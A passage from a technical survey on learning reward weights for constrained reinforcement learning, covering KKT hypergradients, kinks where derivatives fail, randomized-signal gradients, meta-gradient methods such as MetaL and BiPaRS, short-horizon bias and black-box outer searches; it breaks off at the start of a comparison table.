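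$$\begin{pmatrix} M & D^\top \\ D & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d\theta^*/dw \\ d\lambda/dw \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla^2_{\theta w} G \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If no limit is active, the system reduces to the unconstrained formula, $M\, d\theta^*/dw = \nabla^2_{\theta w} G$. With active limits, the bottom row gives $D\, d\theta^*/dw = 0$, so to first order the policy can move only in directions that leave every active cost unchanged. Where a change in the weights would push the policy past a limit, the multipliers change instead.

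In the example at $w = 0.9$, $M$ is $0.5/(0.6 \times 0.4) = 2.083$, $D$ is 1 and the mixed derivative is 2. The bottom row gives $dp/dw = 0$, and the top row then gives $d\lambda/dw = 2$, which matches the slope of $2w - 1.203$.

An outer procedure could use the slope of the multiplier to jump directly to the end of the flat stretch. The multiplier is 0.597 and falls by 2 for each unit decrease in $w$, so it reaches zero, and the policy starts to respond, once $w$ has fallen by about 0.3. This prediction is exact here because the multiplier is linear in $w$, but it would be approximate in a larger problem.

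### How much of the gradient is lost

*You Shall Pass* (2023) proves a general version of this stall for systems in which a model predicts the inputs to an optimization problem. Its zero-gradient theorem assumes that every active constraint has a positive multiplier. If the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the solution is a combination of the active constraints' gradients, the model receives a zero gradient, even if its prediction is far from the best one.

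The same holds for reward weights because the KKT system includes the equation $D\, d\theta^*/dw = 0$. The policy's response to the weights is therefore perpendicular to the gradient of each active cost and to any linear combination of those gradients. Each additional active limit can remove another direction in which the policy can respond, and if the limits fix the policy completely, the hypergradient is zero for every outer objective.

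The two-action policy has only one degree of freedom, so one active limit is enough to remove the whole hypergradient. BRUCE's network has many parameters, and only two costs are limited, energy use and asymmetry. The gradient of $F$ would rarely be an exact combination of the two cost gradients, so I expect the limits to remove only part of the hypergradient.

Adding a third action, C, that serves a third goal shows how the budget can remove only part of the information in the derivative. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the agent would choose A 67% of the time without the budget. With the budget, it chooses A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Moving 0.01 of weight from the first goal to the other two in equal parts doesn't change these shares. Moving 0.01 from the third goal to the second raises the share of B from 20% to 20.4%. The outer procedure can still learn how to balance the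 second and third goals, but it gets no information about the weight on the first.

### When the derivative fails to exist

The KKT system gives a unique derivative if the trained policy is a unique and stable optimum, the multipliers are unique, and the same limits remain active for all nearby weights. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how restrictive the standard versions of these requirements are.

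The multipliers are unique if the gradients of the active costs are linearly independent. Suppose a second limit, on wear, also caps action A at 60%. At $w = 0.9$ the two multipliers must add up to 0.597, but any nonnegative split of that total is valid. The matrix in the KKT system then has two identical rows, so it has no inverse. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, the inner problem maximizes $y$ subject to $y \le 1$ and $y \le x$. As $x$ rises past 1, the multiplier of the limit $y \le 1$ jumps from 0 to 1.

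This failure is relatively easy to avoid for reward weights. If the constraints don't depend on the outer variable, a tiny random change to each budget will, with probability one, make the gradients independent for every value of that variable. For example, changing the wear limit from 60% to 60.1% leaves only the original limit active.

A change in which limits are active is harder to avoid. In the two-action example, this change happens at $w \approx 0.601$, where the policy has just reached the budget and the multiplier is still zero. *Efficient Gradient Approximation Method for Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2023) calls a limit in this state "non-strictly active". The slope of $p(w)$ is 0.96 just below this weight and zero just above it, so the derivative doesn't exist there.

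An algorithm can still pick a slope at such a point. *First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) sets the multiplier's derivative, which is arbitrary there, to zero. This amounts to treating the limit as inactive. In the example, it gives a slope of 0.96 and a hypergradient of −0.096, so the search moves towards better weights.

Another option is the Clarke subdifferential, which for a single weight contains both one-sided slopes and every value between them. At the kink in $F$, it is the interval from −0.096 to 0. Because this interval includes zero, the kink counts as a stationary point, and an algorithm guaranteed only to find stationary points could stop there.

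Many proofs avoid kinks by making the strong assumption that every active limit has a positive multiplier at every value of the outer variable. Jiang and colleagues show that this assumption, together with independent gradients, implies that the set of active limits never changes along a continuous path of solutions. Changing the reward weights could then never move a policy onto or off its cost limit.

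They also show that small adjustments to the problem can't always fix this. In one example, the inner problem finds the point in a disc of radius 1 closest to $(x, 0)$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the solution moves from the centre to the edge, where the constraint becomes active at $x = 1$. A small change to the objective or the disc can shift this transition but not remove it, even though the constraint doesn't depend on $x$.

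However, after a small random change to the objective and constraints, the standard conditions hold at almost every $x$. An outer search will then almost never land exactly on a kink, but computing the derivative can still be difficult near one. At $w = 0.60$, $p$ is 0.0013 below the budget. An algorithm that estimates $p$ by counting actions needs about 140,000 actions to get a standard error of 0.0013. With fewer, the estimate doesn't reliably show whether the budget is active, and so whether the slope is 0.96 or 0. Some methods avoid identifying the active constraints by keeping every constraint in the system, but their matrix becomes nearly singular close to a kink, where both the multiplier and the unused budget approach zero.

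The trained policy may not be unique, or it may disappear as the weights change. One example is the robot that chooses a fixed effort $u$, reaches a speed of $u^2$ and has an effort budget of 0.5. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on saving effort, training maximizes $wu^2 - (1-w)u$. When $w$ is between 0.5 and 1, standing still and using the whole budget are both local optima. They tie at $w = 2/3$, and the best effort jumps from 0 to 0.5 as $w$ rises past that value.

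Training in small steps doesn't track the best effort as $w$ changes. If the robot starts at $u = 0.5$ and $w$ gradually falls, it keeps using the whole budget even after standing still becomes better. The multiplier, $2w - 1$, reaches zero at $w = 0.5$. Below that weight, the gradient drives the effort to zero, and $F$ may jump as well.

In another example by Jiang and colleagues, a local minimum at $\sqrt{x}$ and a local maximum at $-\sqrt{x}$ merge and disappear as $x$ falls to zero. The constraints and their multipliers are well behaved throughout, but the derivative of the minimum's position is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, which is 50 at $x = 0.0001$ and grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero.

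An entropy bonus prevents ties if the agent can use any policy, but a neural network can still have several local optima. The bonus also doesn't prevent kinks, as the two-action example shows.

### Differentiating the training run

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, first extended the penalty method to constrained reinforcement learning. They penalized both of its policies, the one with the bonus for $F$ and the one without, for any cost above the budget. This added penalty is not differentiable at the budget, where constrained policies tend to end up, so they analysed a smoothed version of the problem and obtained a bound of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples.

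That bound doesn't solve the stall in the two-action example. The proof assumes a variant of the PL condition, under which the slope of the outer objective can be zero only where the objective is at its best value. The flat stretch above $w = 0.601$ violates this assumption. The method's estimate of the slope at $w = 0.9$ is also zero. With a bonus of $\sigma F$, the slope of the inner objective at $p = 0.6$ is $0.597 - 0.1\sigma$, which is positive for any $\sigma$ below about 6. For such $\sigma$, if the penalty is steep enough to enforce the budget, the policies with and without the bonus both end at $p = 0.6$, so the difference between them is zero.

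The current version of Saxena and Aggarwal's paper, *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, uses a different method. It differentiates the average result of a fixed, randomized training algorithm instead of the exact constrained optimum, which may be unstable.

The algorithm always starts from the same policy, with a multiplier of zero. In each of $K$ rounds it estimates an improvement to the policy, takes a step in that direction, measures the cost and adjusts the multiplier, which must stay between zero and a fixed ceiling. At the end, it returns one of the $K$ policies at random. Let $Z$ be the complete record of such a run, $\theta(Z)$ the parameters of the returned policy, and $P_w$ the probability distribution of records under weights $w$. If $F$ depends on the weights only through the policy, the outer objective is

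$$\Phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P_w}\big[F(\pi_{\theta(Z)})\big].$$

Differentiating this directly would mean following the effect of $w$ through every update, including those where the multiplier hits its ceiling. To avoid this, the algorithm never uses the actual rewards and costs. It replaces each value $a$, which must lie between $-B$ and $B$, with a random signal:

$$+2B \ \text{ with probability } \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{4B}, \qquad -2B \ \text{ with probability } \tfrac12 - \tfrac{a}{4B}.$$

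For a value of 0.1 and a bound of 1, training receives +2 with probability 0.525 and −2 with probability 0.475. The mean is $2 \times 0.525 - 2 \times 0.475 = 0.1$, the same as the original value.

The two possible signals don't depend on the weights. Two runs with the same states, actions, signals and other random choices produce the same final policy, even if their weights differ. The weights affect only how likely each run is, and that probability is easy to differentiate.

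Suppose the value of 0.1 is a weighted reward with $w = 0.5$, in which the first goal earns 0.4 and the second −0.2. Raising $w$ by 0.01 raises the value to 0.106 and the probability of +2 to 0.5265. The derivative of the log-probability is $0.6/2.1 = 0.286$ if the signal is +2 and $-0.6/1.9 = -0.316$ if it is −2. Adding up these derivatives over all signals in a run gives the run's score $S$, and the gradient is

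$$\frac{d\Phi}{dw} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(\pi_{\theta(Z)}) - F(\pi_{\theta_0})\big)\, S(Z;w)\Big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting policy. The gradient is positive if the runs that a higher weight makes more likely also tend to end with better policies. Subtracting $F(\pi_{\theta_0})$ doesn't change the average, because $S$ has a mean of zero.

The formula is easy to check on a run with a single signal. Suppose a signal of +2 leads to a policy with $F = 1$, while −2 leaves the starting policy in place, with $F = 0$. Then $\Phi$ equals the probability of +2. When $w$ rises by 0.01, this probability rises from 0.525 to 0.5265, a slope of 0.15. The formula gives the same slope, $0.525 \times 1 \times 0.286 = 0.15$.

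This method needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a list of active constraints, and $\Phi$ has a derivative even at weights where the exact optimum has a kink or a jump. The weights can also matter where the exact optimum is flat because, as Saxena and Aggarwal point out, rewards can improve the outcome of a finite training run without changing the exact constrained optimum.

In the two-action example at $w = 0.9$, the multiplier starts at zero, so the policy exceeds the budget until the multiplier has grown. A lower weight reduces this overshoot and improves the average $F$ over the run, which gives the outer procedure a nonzero slope. This slope comes from the training process rather than the final policy, and it fades as training becomes longer and more accurate. The method therefore provides a derivative where there was none, but the outer procedure may still remain stalled.

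### The cost of the guarantee

The main theorem bounds the error at both levels. The squared length of the gradient of $\Phi$ is at most $\epsilon_o$ on average, and the returned policy's shortfall in return and its excess cost are each at most a constant times $\delta$, plus an error that depends on the policy class. Ignoring logarithms and constants, reaching these bounds takes $\delta^{-6}\epsilon_o^{-2}$ steps in the environment. If both targets equal $\epsilon$, the number of steps is $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 256. Since $\epsilon_o$ bounds the squared length of the gradient, halving the length itself along with $\delta$ multiplies the number of steps by 1,024.

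The power of six comes from the length of the training runs. A run with accuracy $\delta$ takes about $\delta^{-2}$ steps. A longer run also has more random signals, so the gradient estimates are noisier and the gradient of $\Phi$ can change faster as the weights change. Each of these two effects multiplies the number of outer steps by $\delta^{-2}$. Saxena and Aggarwal note that this isn't a lower bound, so a better method might need far fewer samples.

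For unconstrained problems, Saxena and colleagues give a bound of $\epsilon^{-2}$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the unconstrained bound is 100 and the constrained bound is 100 million, before constants. The two aren't directly comparable, because the unconstrained bound concerns the gradient at the exact optimum, while the constrained one concerns the average result of a particular training algorithm. Much of the gap also comes from how the constrained method estimates its gradient, not from the cost limit.

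Replacing the values with random signals keeps their means but adds a lot of noise. A reward of exactly 0.1 becomes a signal with a standard deviation of almost 2, and training would need about 400 signals to estimate that reward with a standard error of 0.1.

The noise in the outer gradient is worse. Each estimate of a policy improvement uses trajectories of random length, with an average of $2/(1-\gamma)$ reward signals in total, or about 333 with BRUCE's discount factor of 0.994. A run of 100 rounds with 12 such estimates per round then has about 400,000 reward signals. If they all resembled the signal in the example, the score $S$ would have a standard deviation of about 190. If the final policies also differed from the starting policy by about 0.1 in $F$, measuring the gradient with a standard error of 0.1 would take roughly 36,000 complete training runs.

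The theorem also assumes the Slater condition, which requires that, for every setting of the outer variables, some policy stays within the budget by at least a fixed margin. This is a strong assumption if the outer level can change the costs. If it changes only the reward weights, the costs and budgets stay the same, so one such policy is enough for all settings. The ceiling on the multiplier must also be high enough, and a smaller margin requires a higher ceiling.

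Training also needs a simulator that can return to a state the agent has visited and continue from it twice, once with the original action and once with a new one. Comparing the two continuations shows how good the original action was. A physical robot can't normally return to exactly the same state, so the method as written is limited to simulation.

The assumptions about the policy are hard to meet with ordinary networks. The set of actions must be finite, and every change in the parameters must measurably change the action probabilities. ReLU networks violate the second requirement for the same reason that their Hessians have no inverse.

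The errors in return and cost also have a floor that longer training doesn't lower. This floor depends on how well the policy class can represent improvements. Saxena and Aggarwal construct a policy class that satisfies all the assumptions at once, and its action probabilities don't depend on the state. But the floor they derive for this class exceeds the largest possible difference between two returns, so the theorem gives no useful bound on return or cost there.

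Neither version of the paper reports experiments, so it is unknown how noisy the gradient would be on a real task or whether the method could find good reward weights in a reasonable time.

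## Meta-gradients through a few learning steps

Differentiating whole training runs may take thousands of runs for a single gradient estimate. Meta-gradient methods need much less computation because they differentiate only the last one or few steps of training and test the updated policy on fresh data.

### Differentiating one update

Without cost limits or an entropy bonus, one step with learning rate $\eta$ takes the policy parameters from $\theta$ to

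$$\tilde\theta(w) = \theta + \eta \sum_i w_i\, \nabla J_i(\theta).$$

Each weight only scales the policy gradient for its own goal, so the derivative of $\tilde\theta$ with respect to $w_i$ is $\eta\, \nabla J_i(\theta)$. If $F$ depends on the weights only through the policy, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = \eta\, \nabla F(\tilde\theta)^\top\, \nabla J_i(\theta).$$

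The meta-gradient has the same form as the hypergradient, with the learning rate $\eta$ in place of the inverse Hessian $M^{-1}$. It therefore needs no second derivatives, but it scales steep and flat directions equally.

The two gradients should come from different data, because shared sampling errors would bias their product. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the formula further by evaluating both gradients at the old policy, which is accurate if the outer gradient changes little during the step. For language models, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses the same dot product with the sum of all rewards as $F$, and *AMFT* (2025) balances imitation against reinforcement learning with a one-step meta-gradient.

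In the two-action example at $w = 0.5$, the fully trained policy responds to the weight with a slope of 1. If the agent adjusts $p$ directly with a learning rate of 0.1, the slope after one step is only 0.2, so the meta-gradient is 0.02 instead of 0.1. Each further step multiplies the slope by 0.8 and adds 0.2, so the slope is 0.36 after two steps, 0.49 after three and 0.89 after ten.

In general, let $Z_k$ be the derivative of the parameters after $k$ steps with respect to the weights. Then

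$$Z_{k+1} = (I - \eta M)\, Z_k + \eta\, \nabla^2_{\theta w} G.$$

If training converges, $Z_k$ approaches $M^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta w} G$, the response in the hypergradient formula. Using the matrix $I - \eta M$ takes a lot of computation for a large network, so *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) replaced it with a single number $\mu$ between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 0$, the estimated response includes only the latest step. In the two-action example, $\mu = 0.8$ would be exact, while $\mu = 1$ would make the estimated response grow without limit.

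Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients to adjust settings of the return during training. In the same year, Zheng, Oh and Singh applied the idea to rewards. Their agent learns from an additional reward, which the outer level adjusts to increase the task return. Bahrpeyma traces the general approach back to Sorg, Singh and Lewis, who in 2010 used gradient ascent to improve reward parameters during learning.

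### One step at a cost limit

The one-step formula also differs from the hypergradient when a budget is active. In the two-action example with a 60% limit on action A, the hypergradient is zero at $w = 0.9$ because the multiplier adjusts to cancel any small change in the weight. A one-step method holds the multiplier fixed while it differentiates the policy update, so the slope of $p$ is still 0.2, and with a target of 55% the meta-gradient is −0.02.

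With an outer learning rate of 0.5, each adjustment lowers the weight by 0.01. If the multiplier adjusts quickly enough, the weight reaches 0.6 after about 30 adjustments. The policy then starts to respond, and the search can continue to 0.55. On the flat stretch, the meta-gradient is a wrong estimate of how the trained policy responds, but it moves the search past that stretch.

The same error can also raise a weight without improving the policy. If the designer wants A 70% of the time, every weight above 0.601 gives the best feasible policy. The meta-gradient at $w = 0.9$ is still 0.04, so the outer procedure keeps raising the weight until the second goal has no weight left, while the multiplier rises to hold the policy at 60%. This does no harm in this example, but in a larger task the second goal could matter in situations where the budget isn't active.

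### Separate weights for each agent

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) applies one-step meta-gradients directly to the weights of several objectives. The designer gives the team of agents a fixed set of weights, and each agent also has its own learned weights, which a softmax keeps positive and summing to 1.

A shared critic estimates the team's return on each objective separately. To measure one agent's contribution, the critic compares the action the agent took with the agent's average action, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. The agent's learned weights combine these contributions into one training signal. After the policy update, the agents collect a new trajectory, which is evaluated with the designer's weights. The experiments use $\mu = 0$.

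The tests cover four cooperation tasks in which simulated particles must, for example, spread out or form a line. The objectives are task reward and energy use. Each method trains for five million steps. The table shows hypervolume with standard deviations, and higher hypervolume is better.

| Task | No learned weights | One weight vector per agent | Weights that change with the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
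| Spread | 1,570 ± 9 | 1,581 ± 30 | 1,595 ± 20 |
| Formation | 2,179 ± 23 | 2,187 ± 8 | 2,196 ± 16 |
| Line | 1,959 ± 26 | 1,957 ± 22 | 1,966 ± 24 |
| Reference | 2,567 ± 22 | 2,587 ± 28 | 2,587 ± 28 |

The largest gain, 1.6% in Spread, is the only one that exceeds the standard deviations of both methods. The version in the last column also feeds the weights into the policy network, so its gains may not come from better weights alone. Small gains are to be expected because the outer objective is the return under the designer's weights, so learned weights can help only by making up for imperfect training. Energy use has no budget in these tasks.

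### Weights for each state and action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the weight vary much more finely. Their method, BiPaRS, starts with a task reward $r$ and a shaping reward $f$, an extra signal that is supposed to speed up learning. It trains the policy on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\, f(s,a),$$

where a network with parameters $\phi$ sets the weight $z_\phi$ for each state and action. The outer objective is the return on $r$ alone. Its gradient depends on how the policy responds to $\phi$, which BiPaRS can approximate in three ways.

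*Explicit mapping* gives the policy network the weights as an extra input and differentiates the network with respect to them. This takes little compute, but it measures how the current network's output changes with the weights, which may differ from how retraining would change the policy. *Meta-gradient learning* differentiates one policy update, treating the earlier parameters as constant. *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also carries forward the derivatives from earlier updates, using the full formula for $Z_k$. It stores a matrix with one entry for each pair of policy parameter and weight parameter. For a dozen ordinary reward weights, that would take as much memory as a dozen copies of the policy network.

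The first experiments use cartpole, where an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero otherwise. The shaping reward is 0.1 for a push that reduces the pole's tilt. With a fixed set of possible pushes, PPO alone reached about 170 steps, while all the methods with shaping came close to 200. With continuous pushes, the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 under the one-step method and to 1.8 under the incremental method.

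Hu and colleagues then reversed the shaping reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 for each push that reduced the tilt. Adding this reward directly kept performance low throughout training. With continuous pushes, explicit mapping recovered to about 130 steps and the other two versions to about 180. They recovered because the learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty back into a reward. New policies trained with these weights from the start learned faster than PPO without shaping and ended up performing better.

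A single weight for the whole task produced faster and better learning than all three versions of BiPaRS when the shaping reward was uniformly helpful or uniformly harmful. State-dependent weights did better only when the shaping reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left. So a separate weight for every state doesn't justify its extra parameters unless a reward's usefulness differs between states.

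Results on five simulated robot tasks show why cost limits should not depend on such weights. The shaping reward penalized average joint torque above 0.25, a quantity that earlier work had used as a constraint. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the one-step and incremental versions of BiPaRS first reduced torque, then increased it again, and earned far more task reward than the methods without learned weights. This behaviour is right for an outer objective that counts only task reward, but if the torque limit had been needed to protect the motors, BiPaRS would have learned weights that did not enforce it.

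BiPaRS also does not guarantee that the learned weights preserve the best policy for the task. In a 2026 review, Bahrpeyma found no method that both tunes a shaping reward using measured return and has such a guarantee, although nothing in principle rules out the combination.

### Learning how fast the multiplier moves

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, keep the cost limit and its Lagrange multiplier. They worked at DeepMind on cases where someone has set the budget badly, so that the agent may be unable to meet it. Their method, MetaL, learns the multiplier's learning rate instead of the multiplier itself:

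$$\lambda' = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\, e^{\alpha}\, (C(\pi) - b)\big).$$

The base rate $\eta_\lambda$ is fixed, and $\alpha$ is learned. At $\alpha = 0$ the multiplier moves at the base rate, and at $\alpha = -5$ it moves about 150 times more slowly.

MetaL builds on D4PG, an algorithm for continuous control in which a critic predicts returns and the policy learns from the critic. The critic trains on the penalized reward $r - \lambda' c$. MetaL then measures the critic's prediction error on a held-out part of the batch:

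$$\delta = r - \lambda' c + \gamma Q_T(s',a') - Q_{\theta'}(s,a).$$

Here $Q_{\theta'}$ is the updated critic and $Q_T$ is a slower-moving copy that supplies the training target. The outer loss is $\delta^2$. Since $\alpha$ affects it through the multiplier, both directly and through the critic's update, the derivative is

$$\frac{d\delta^2}{d\alpha} = -2\delta c\;\eta_\lambda e^{\alpha}\,(C(\pi)-b)\,\big(1 - 2\eta_c\, \nabla Q_{\theta'}^\top \nabla Q_\theta\big),$$

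where $\eta_c$ is the critic's learning rate. MetaL subtracts a small multiple of this from $\alpha$.

The four tasks are swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. The constraints limit quantities such as joint angles and joint velocities. Calian and colleagues combined each task with three budgets and four safety settings, some of which made the budget impossible to meet, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They scored each method by its penalized return, which is the return (at most 1,000) minus 1,000 times the average cost above the budget.

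| Method | Penalized return | Return | Cost above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaL | 678 | 921 | 0.24 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 on cost | 641 | 907 | 0.27 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 512 | 684 | 0.17 |
| Standard Lagrangian | 479 | 648 | 0.17 |
| D4PG without constraints | 433 | 928 | 0.49 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 209 | 385 | 0.18 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 119 | 315 | 0.20 |

MetaL has the highest penalized return with a penalty weight of 1,000, which the researchers chose to give the return and the constraints equal importance. Based on the averages, MetaL ranks first for any penalty weight between about 26 and 3,350. A designer who cares enough about the limit to set a higher penalty would prefer a fixed weight of 1, or the standard Lagrangian method at still higher penalties.

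The results for each task are less favourable to MetaL. The table below gives penalized returns, with the best of the four fixed weights chosen separately for each task.

| Task | MetaL | Best fixed weight | Standard Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 657 | 649 (weight 0.1) | 504 |
| Humanoid | 383 | 258 (weight 0.1) | −170 |
| Quadruped | 828 | 837 (weight 1) | 773 |
| Walker | 843 | 851 (weight 1) | 807 |

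MetaL's advantage over a tuned fixed weight comes entirely from the humanoid task. On the other three tasks, MetaL averages 776 and the best fixed weights average 779, but with MetaL the designer doesn't have to search for those weights. MetaL is still sensitive to the multiplier's initial learning rate, although it beat the standard Lagrangian method at every rate Calian and colleagues tested.

### When the budget cannot be met

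If no policy can meet the budget, $C(\pi) - b$ stays positive and the standard multiplier keeps rising. The penalty eventually dominates the reward, so the agent gives up most of its return to reduce violations it can't eliminate. Calian and colleagues show this in a version of cartpole with a budget of 0.115.

With MetaL, $\alpha$ fell in this test, which reduced the effective learning rate $\eta_\lambda e^\alpha$ almost to zero, and the multiplier settled at a finite value. The update to $\alpha$ also contains the factor $e^\alpha$, so $\alpha$ changed more slowly as it fell. From then on, the agent maximized its return under a nearly fixed penalty and kept a reasonable return while exceeding the budget.

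However, MetaL can also exceed attainable budgets. On the walker, the budgets range from 0.057 to 0.097, and the standard Lagrangian method exceeded them by less than 0.01 on average. MetaL exceeded them by 0.13, more than the largest budget, while raising the return from 810 to 976. MetaL is a method for soft limits, where some violation is acceptable in exchange for more return.

The outer loss helps explain this because it measures how well the critic predicts and does not directly reward a higher return or a lower cost. When a costly step has $\delta > 0$, the critic's prediction is below its target. A larger penalty would lower the target and reduce the error, so $\alpha$ rises if the agent is over budget. (This assumes that the last bracket in the derivative is positive, which is true at the critic's learning rate of 0.0001 unless the dot product exceeds 5,000.) If the prediction is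 above the target, $\alpha$ falls instead. The direction depends on whether the critic's prediction is too low or too high, which may be unrelated to whether the penalty is too small.

In the attainable version of cartpole, $\alpha$ rose at first, although the agent was over budget there too. Since $C(\pi) - b$ was positive in both versions, the formula implies that $\alpha$ must have moved in opposite directions because of the critic's errors or its gradients. Calian and colleagues tried other outer losses. The policy's loss alone performed worst, and adding it to the critic's loss gave no improvement. They suggest that an accurate critic matters most because D4PG's policy learns from it. They did not report using penalized return, the score they used to compare methods, as an outer loss.

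### Learning the penalty, the multiplier or the budget

Calian and colleagues also tested MeSh, in which a network rescales the penalty and adds an offset to the reward at each step. One critic trains on this modified reward, and a second critic, trained on the ordinary penalized reward, evaluates the updated policy. MeSh is more flexible than MetaL but performed worse. In single-seed tests on cartpole, its penalized return ranged from −200 to 542 depending on the reward formula and the limits for the scale and offset.

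Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the multiplier itself. Their agents learn from an expert's behaviour and must keep their costs at or below the expert's. The method, MALM, makes the usual multiplier update on 70% of each batch and then a second one on the remaining 30%, by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A^r(s,a) - \lambda\, d(s,a))^2\big].$$

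$A^r$ is the action's advantage on the learned imitation reward, and the cost $d$ is 0 or 1 in these tasks. The $\lambda$ that minimizes this expression is the average advantage of the costly actions. If costly actions earn 0.3 more than average, the second update moves the multiplier towards 0.3, where the penalty cancels their benefit. This is a sensible weight on cost relative to reward, but the loss doesn't include the budget, so the first update has to enforce the budget.

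Shao and colleagues compared MALM with six other methods on 12 tasks, with five seeds each. MALM had the best penalized return on five tasks. The same algorithm with only the ordinary multiplier update beat MALM on seven of the 12 tasks, but it failed badly on several others and averaged 0.40 against MALM's 0.55.

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) uses a meta-gradient to tune the constraint budget. The budget affects the next multiplier, which affects the next policy, so the meta-gradient is computed by differentiating through both updates. The budget starts at a loose value, and the outer update moves it in the direction that lowers the policy's penalized return, to make the budget reflect the policy's worst case. A second meta-gradient adjusts how much the agent explores.

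They compared this with a Lagrangian method with a hand-tuned, fixed budget. The share of episodes with a violation fell in three of five simulated tasks, for example from 69% to 20% for a robot closing a drawer. It rose in the other two, from 42% to 49% for a humanoid and from 10% to 31% for a car. They also trained a physical robot arm to pour coffee, counting spills and collisions as violations. Learning the budget makes sense when nobody knows what the limit should be, but it can't replace a limit set by a battery or a safety rule.

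MetaL, MALM and Meta SAC-Lag do not learn how to weigh several task rewards against each other. Xia and Herrmann's method does, but it does not include cost budgets.

### The bias of looking a few steps ahead

A change in the reward weights can improve the next update but make the final policy worse. Suppose a robot's policy has two parameters, one for balance and one for stride length, and increasing either by one unit raises $F$ by 1. The inner objective has a curvature of 10 for balance and 0.1 for stride length, so training adjusts balance more quickly. Increasing the weight on smoothness adds 1 to the gradient for balance and subtracts 0.05 from the gradient for stride length.

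If the policy starts out fully trained for the old weight and the learning rate is 0.05, the effect on $F$ after $k$ steps, per unit of weight, is

$$\frac{1 - 0.5^k}{10} - 0.05 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.995^k}{0.1}.$$

| Steps after the change | Effect on $F$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.048 |
| 10 | +0.075 |
| 45 | −0.001 |
| 100 | −0.097 |
| 2,000 | −0.400 |

With a horizon of up to 44 learning steps, the method raises the weight, although this makes the finished gait worse. With 100 steps, the gradient has the right sign but captures only a quarter of the final effect. BRUCE's training runs last 2,000 updates.

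Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named this effect and studied it for the learning rates of neural networks. Lowering the learning rate quickly reduces the fluctuations caused by noisy gradients, but the resulting slower progress shows up only later. On standard benchmarks, methods with a 100-step horizon chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. MetaL also picks a learning rate, using the result of a single step, so it may have a related bias. However, its outer loss is different, so the benchmark findings don't transfer directly.

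One remedy is to carry the response forward from earlier steps, as incremental BiPaRS does and as Xu and colleagues approximate with $\mu$. This made little difference in Hu and colleagues' tests, where the one-step and incremental versions both did well on Hopper and came close to 180 steps with the reversed shaping reward. Another option is to differentiate through a longer stretch of training, but this takes more memory and computing, and the estimates can become noisier.

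In reinforcement learning, an algorithm has to estimate the second derivatives from samples. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) found in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that the usual estimators always add bias and can also add variance, so including the second derivatives does not necessarily make the meta-gradient more accurate.

A different bias arises when the outer loss relies on a critic that the learned settings have influenced. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) examines this bias for a learned discount factor. If the discount factor becomes too low, the critic ignores distant rewards, and an outer loss based on that critic doesn't reflect the error. The agent may then learn a short-sighted policy. Training a second critic for the outer loss removed this bias with little overhead, prevented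 the failure in a small test environment and improved results on a harder task.

For reward weights, the equivalent mistake would be to judge new weights with a critic that predicts the return under those same weights. Xia and Herrmann avoid this by predicting each objective separately and applying the designer's weights afterwards, and MeSh avoids it with its second critic. MetaL does not separate its critic from its multiplier, which appears in the critic's target.

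Short-horizon bias would remain even with a perfect critic, because it comes from the length of training the outer procedure covers. Vuorio and colleagues therefore also compared meta-gradients with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the settings and keep a weighted average of those that worked. Evolution strategies don't differentiate through the policy updates, so they can evaluate a change after much longer training.

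## Outer loops that treat training as a black box

Evolution strategies are one of several methods that treat inner training as a black box. The outer procedure picks reward weights, trains a policy with them, measures $F$, and uses the score to choose the next weights. This doesn't require knowing how the policy responds to small changes in the weights, so the inner learner can be any algorithm that returns a policy, including one that enforces cost budgets with multipliers. The main drawback is that each score usually requires a full training run.

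Black-box search can escape the flat stretches that stop gradient methods. In the two-action example with a 60% budget, gradient ascent stalls at $w = 0.9$, but every weight between 0.5 and about 0.6 gives a higher $F$. If we try 20 random weights between 0 and 1, there is an 88% chance that at least one improves $F$. Small random changes around 0.9 wouldn't help, because they stay on the flat stretch.

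Random draws become less effective as the number of weights grows. If a dozen weights each had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the right range, about one draw in a trillion would succeed. The odds are usually much better because some weights hardly matter. Even so, most methods use earlier scores to decide which weights to try next.

### Ways of proposing weights

| Method | Next weights to try | Needs from inner training |
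|---|---|---|
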